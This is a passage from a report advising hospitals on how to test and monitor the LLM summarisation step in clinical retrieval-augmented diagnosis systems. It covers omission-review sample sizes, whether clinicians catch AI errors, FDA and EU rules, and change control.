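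The review does not report how many studies tested their summaries of retrieved text. It counts tests of intermediate results only for the 27 studies of systems that organise their evidence as a graph, and 11 of those reported such a test. A team could therefore have tested both its search and its answers without checking the summary in between. Most of the evidence also comes from outside clinical work, since 140 of the 157 studies tested their systems only offline. Of the other 17, six formally evaluated safety and two checked the evidence for individual statements or citations.

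### What to ask the supplier for

| Request | Reason |
|---|---|
| The summariser's name, exact version, full instruction and length limit | Test results apply only to that combination. |
| The rule that triggers compression | Patients with long records may get a summary while others get the full text. |
| Stored copies of the source text and the summary for each case, with a list of the notes searched | Running the summariser again may not reproduce the error. |
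| Omission rates by severity, with the definition used, the search method and the number of summaries | Rates can't be compared without these details. |
| Diagnoses gained and lost on rare and high-risk cases, from a summariser-swap experiment | An average can hide the loss of a rare disease. |

The stored copies contain patient data, so they need the same protection as the record. The hospital should have access to them without asking the supplier, because it will need them to investigate a missed diagnosis.

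The hospital should set its limits before it sees any results, with a separate limit for each level of severity. The harm scale in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* could serve as a starting point, with omissions that score 4 (potential for permanent harm) or higher treated as critical. Reviewers must judge harm on the assumption that no doctor will notice the omission.

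### How many summaries to review

Suppose that reviewers compare 300 randomly chosen summaries with their sources and find no critical omissions. If a share *p* of all summaries contains one, the chance of finding none in *n* summaries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes the chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 / *n*.

If a review of 300 summaries finds no critical omissions, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit for the rate of such omissions is 0.99%. A hospital that produces 50,000 summaries a year could therefore still have nearly 500 with a critical omission.

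A stricter limit requires reviewing many more summaries. The table gives the number needed to show, at 95% confidence, that the true rate is no higher than the limit.

| Limit | Summaries needed if none has a critical omission | Summaries needed if one does |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 947 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

If each comparison takes a clinician 20 minutes, 2,995 of them take about 1,000 hours. A good summariser could also fail the review. If its true rate of critical omissions is 0.05%, half the limit, there is only a 22% chance that 2,995 summaries will contain none. The hospital would probably have to extend the review, and should decide in advance how many more summaries to check, because adding summaries until the result looks good would invalidate the calculation.

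These numbers assume that the reviewers find every critical omission. If they find only a third, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% after a review of 300 summaries finds none, and showing that the rate is below the 0.1% limit would take about 9,000 summaries. Reviewers should therefore work from a list of facts taken from the source, as in the check by hand, and the hospital should plant known omissions to measure how many they catch.

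A review that finds no errors can also miss a serious problem in a small group. If 2% of patients have cardiac amyloidosis and the summariser drops the decisive finding for half of them, the overall error rate is 1%, which a review of 300 cases with no errors barely rules out. Testing the rare-disease cases separately is much more efficient. If the summariser keeps the decisive finding in all of 59 past cases chosen at random from that group, the hospital can be 95% confident that it loses no more than 5% of such findings. Combining several rare diseases in the 59 would make the cases easier to find, but the summariser could then do much worse on one disease than on the group as a whole.

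A 0.1% limit is realistic mainly for facts that software can check by itself. Software can check every summary against the record system's allergy and drug lists before the answering model reads it, so nobody has to estimate the rate from a sample. For findings that require judgement, a limit of 1% on ordinary cases with a separate test on rare ones is about as much as most hospitals could demonstrate.

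### Whether clinicians catch the errors

Suppliers often cite review by a doctor as a safeguard. Biro and colleagues tested this kind of review in 2025 with AI-written replies to patients' messages. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians each reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained errors. On average they missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician dealt with all four. Even so, 90% of the physicians considered the drafts trustworthy and 75% thought them safe to use.

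Epocrates reports that physicians sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts, which contained factual mistakes or potentially harmful omissions, without any edits. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* notes that the physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors. The study used only four faulty drafts, so it can't show a small difference between those rates, but it gives little reason to expect that clinicians will reliably notice missing information.

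*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports an October 2026 trial that used real discharge documents in a children's emergency department. Of the 117 completed cases, 58 had drafts written by a language model, and clinicians edited 48 of those drafts. They removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions but corrected only 6 of 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations. An invented example of a wrong expansion is "MS" written out as "multiple sclerosis" when it stood for mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. The wrong version reads naturally, so a doctor would have to remember the patient or open the note to catch it.

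Yesil gives no figure for omissions, so the trial doesn't show how often clinicians catch them. Omissions are probably more like the wrong abbreviations than the additions, because they also leave text that reads normally. The trial found no seriously consequential discrepancy in any of the 117 final records. But only 58 of those records began as model drafts, and by the formula used for the 300 summaries, finding none in 58 is still compatible with a rate of up to 5%.

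A wrong diagnosis from the answering model may also influence the doctor checking it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experiment used images and a simulated system with many planted errors, so the effect on written diagnoses in ordinary practice could be much smaller.

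Even a doctor who resists this influence can't tell from the final answer what the summariser left out. If the summariser drops the line about the 74-year-old man's wrist surgery, the summary and the diagnosis of heart failure caused by high blood pressure can be the same as if the record had never mentioned the surgery. A doctor who sees only the summary and the diagnosis can't tell from them whether it did. The doctor could still suspect amyloidosis for other reasons, or remember the operation, but can't count on either.

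The reviewing doctor needs access to the source notes. Links from the summary to the notes are not enough, because they can't show what the summary left out. The screen should also show which notes the system didn't use and any likely omissions flagged by an automatic detector. The doctor shouldn't have to read all 400 notes, since the summary is meant to save that work.

### What US and EU rules require

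Under US law, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth requires the software to be intended to let the clinician "independently review the basis for the recommendations", so that the clinician does not rely primarily on them (quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, replaced its 2022 guidance on these criteria with a revised version on 6 January 2026. The guidance sets out how the agency interprets the law but, as Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* explains, it does not create legally enforceable responsibilities.

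Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA's 2026 guidance on clinical decision support does not specifically mention artificial intelligence, so it is very unlikely to mention summaries that one model writes for another. The nearest example, quoted in Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, is software that drafts a summary of a radiologist's findings, including a recommended diagnosis, for a clinician to revise and finalise. The FDA does not intend to actively regulate such software as a device. But the clinician in that example sees the summary, whereas a summarisation step usually passes its output straight to the answering model.

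The fourth criterion still seems relevant to a hidden summary. According to Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, the software should give the clinician the relevant patient-specific information, along with other knowns and unknowns. A system that shows only its diagnosis and a list of citations would have trouble meeting this if a summariser had removed a finding that pointed to a different one. A supplier that relies on the exemption should be able to explain how a clinician would discover the omission. This is an inference from the criterion, which the FDA may interpret differently.

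On 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for views on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. The paper imposes no requirements, but more specific American rules may follow. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency had received hundreds of comments by early November. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports the paper's approach of judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). Under that approach, a summariser should count as part of the diagnostic system it serves, since its omissions can change the diagnosis.

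In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 classifies software by its intended purpose. Under its Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, which requires assessment by an outside body. The software is in a higher class if a decision could cause serious harm. The AI Act of 2024 classifies AI as high-risk if it is in a device that needs an outside assessment, and requires automatic logs, human oversight and monitoring after sale. Neither law, as adopted, mentions intermediate summaries, but both would cover a summariser that forms part of a diagnostic device. The European Commission proposed amendments to both laws in late 2025, so suppliers need to check the classes and dates against the text in force.

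### When the summariser changes

Replacing the summariser can change diagnoses even if the answering model stays the same, so a hospital should treat it as a change to the clinical system. A better score on general tests is not enough to approve a new summariser, because it could omit fewer facts overall and still omit one that the old one always kept.

Not every change requires every test:

| What changes | Tests to repeat |
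|---|---|
| Summariser model or version | All of them: omission review, diagnoses with and without the summary, rare cases, and the omission detector's threshold |
| Instruction, length limit or output format | The same tests |
| Search tool or rule for choosing notes | Whether decisive findings reach the summariser, then diagnoses with and without the summary |
| Trigger for compression | Cases just above and just below the new trigger |
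| Answering model | Diagnoses with and without the summary, including rare cases |
| Hospital department, patient group or note template | Omission review and detector threshold for the new material |

A supplier may also update a model without changing its name. The contract should require notice of any update and, where possible, let the hospital keep a fixed version. The hospital can also run the same 50 or so past records through the summariser every week and have software check that the decisive findings still appear in the summaries. Because summaries of the same record vary from run to run, the hospital should first measure how often each finding is missing when the model has not changed.

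### Monitoring after approval

Clinicians' reports are useful, but the number of reports is a poor measure of how well the system works. Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, describes a RAG assistant at a European university hospital. After a one-month pilot with 28 physicians, 1,028 people used it over the next five months, yet the volume of feedback fell. Yuksel concludes that routine use makes people less likely to report voluntarily and that hospitals need automated monitoring as well. Users are even less likely to report hidden omissions, because they don't know that anything is missing.

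Software can record the compression ratio, the share of notes searched, any missing allergies or drugs, and the number of omissions the detector flags. A sudden change in any of these deserves investigation. Steady numbers are weaker evidence that the step is working well, because a detector that misses most omissions may keep missing the same ones.

Clinicians should also compare a random sample of summaries with their sources each month. Suppose 5% of summaries normally have an important but not critical omission, and the hospital reviews 100 a month and investigates if ten or more have one. If the rate stays at 5%, this will produce a false alarm about once every three years. If the rate doubles to 10%, the chance of an alarm is 55% in the first month and 80% within two months. Summaries that a detector flags are worth reviewing too, but they must be left out of this count because they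 would make the rate look too high.

Monthly reviews cover too few summaries to prove that critical omissions are very rare. At 100 summaries a month, it would take two and a half years to review the 2,995 needed to show a rate below 0.1%, and the supplier would probably have replaced the summariser by then. A single critical omission should therefore trigger an immediate investigation, even if there has been no statistical alarm.

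Someone also needs the authority to act on the results. For systems in use, Zhao and colleagues suggest incident logs, version tracking, regular audits, thresholds for action, a way to return to an earlier version, and clear responsibility for all of these. They have not tested this list, and only three of their 157 studies covered real-world use or monitoring. For a summarisation step, returning to an earlier version could mean restoring the previous summariser or, if the evidence fits in the context window, giving the answering model the full text. The hospital should test that fallback before approval, because an answering model trained on summaries may do worse with the full text. The hospital should also use the stored copies to find earlier patients whose summaries lost the same kind of finding, since some of them may still have the wrong diagnosis.
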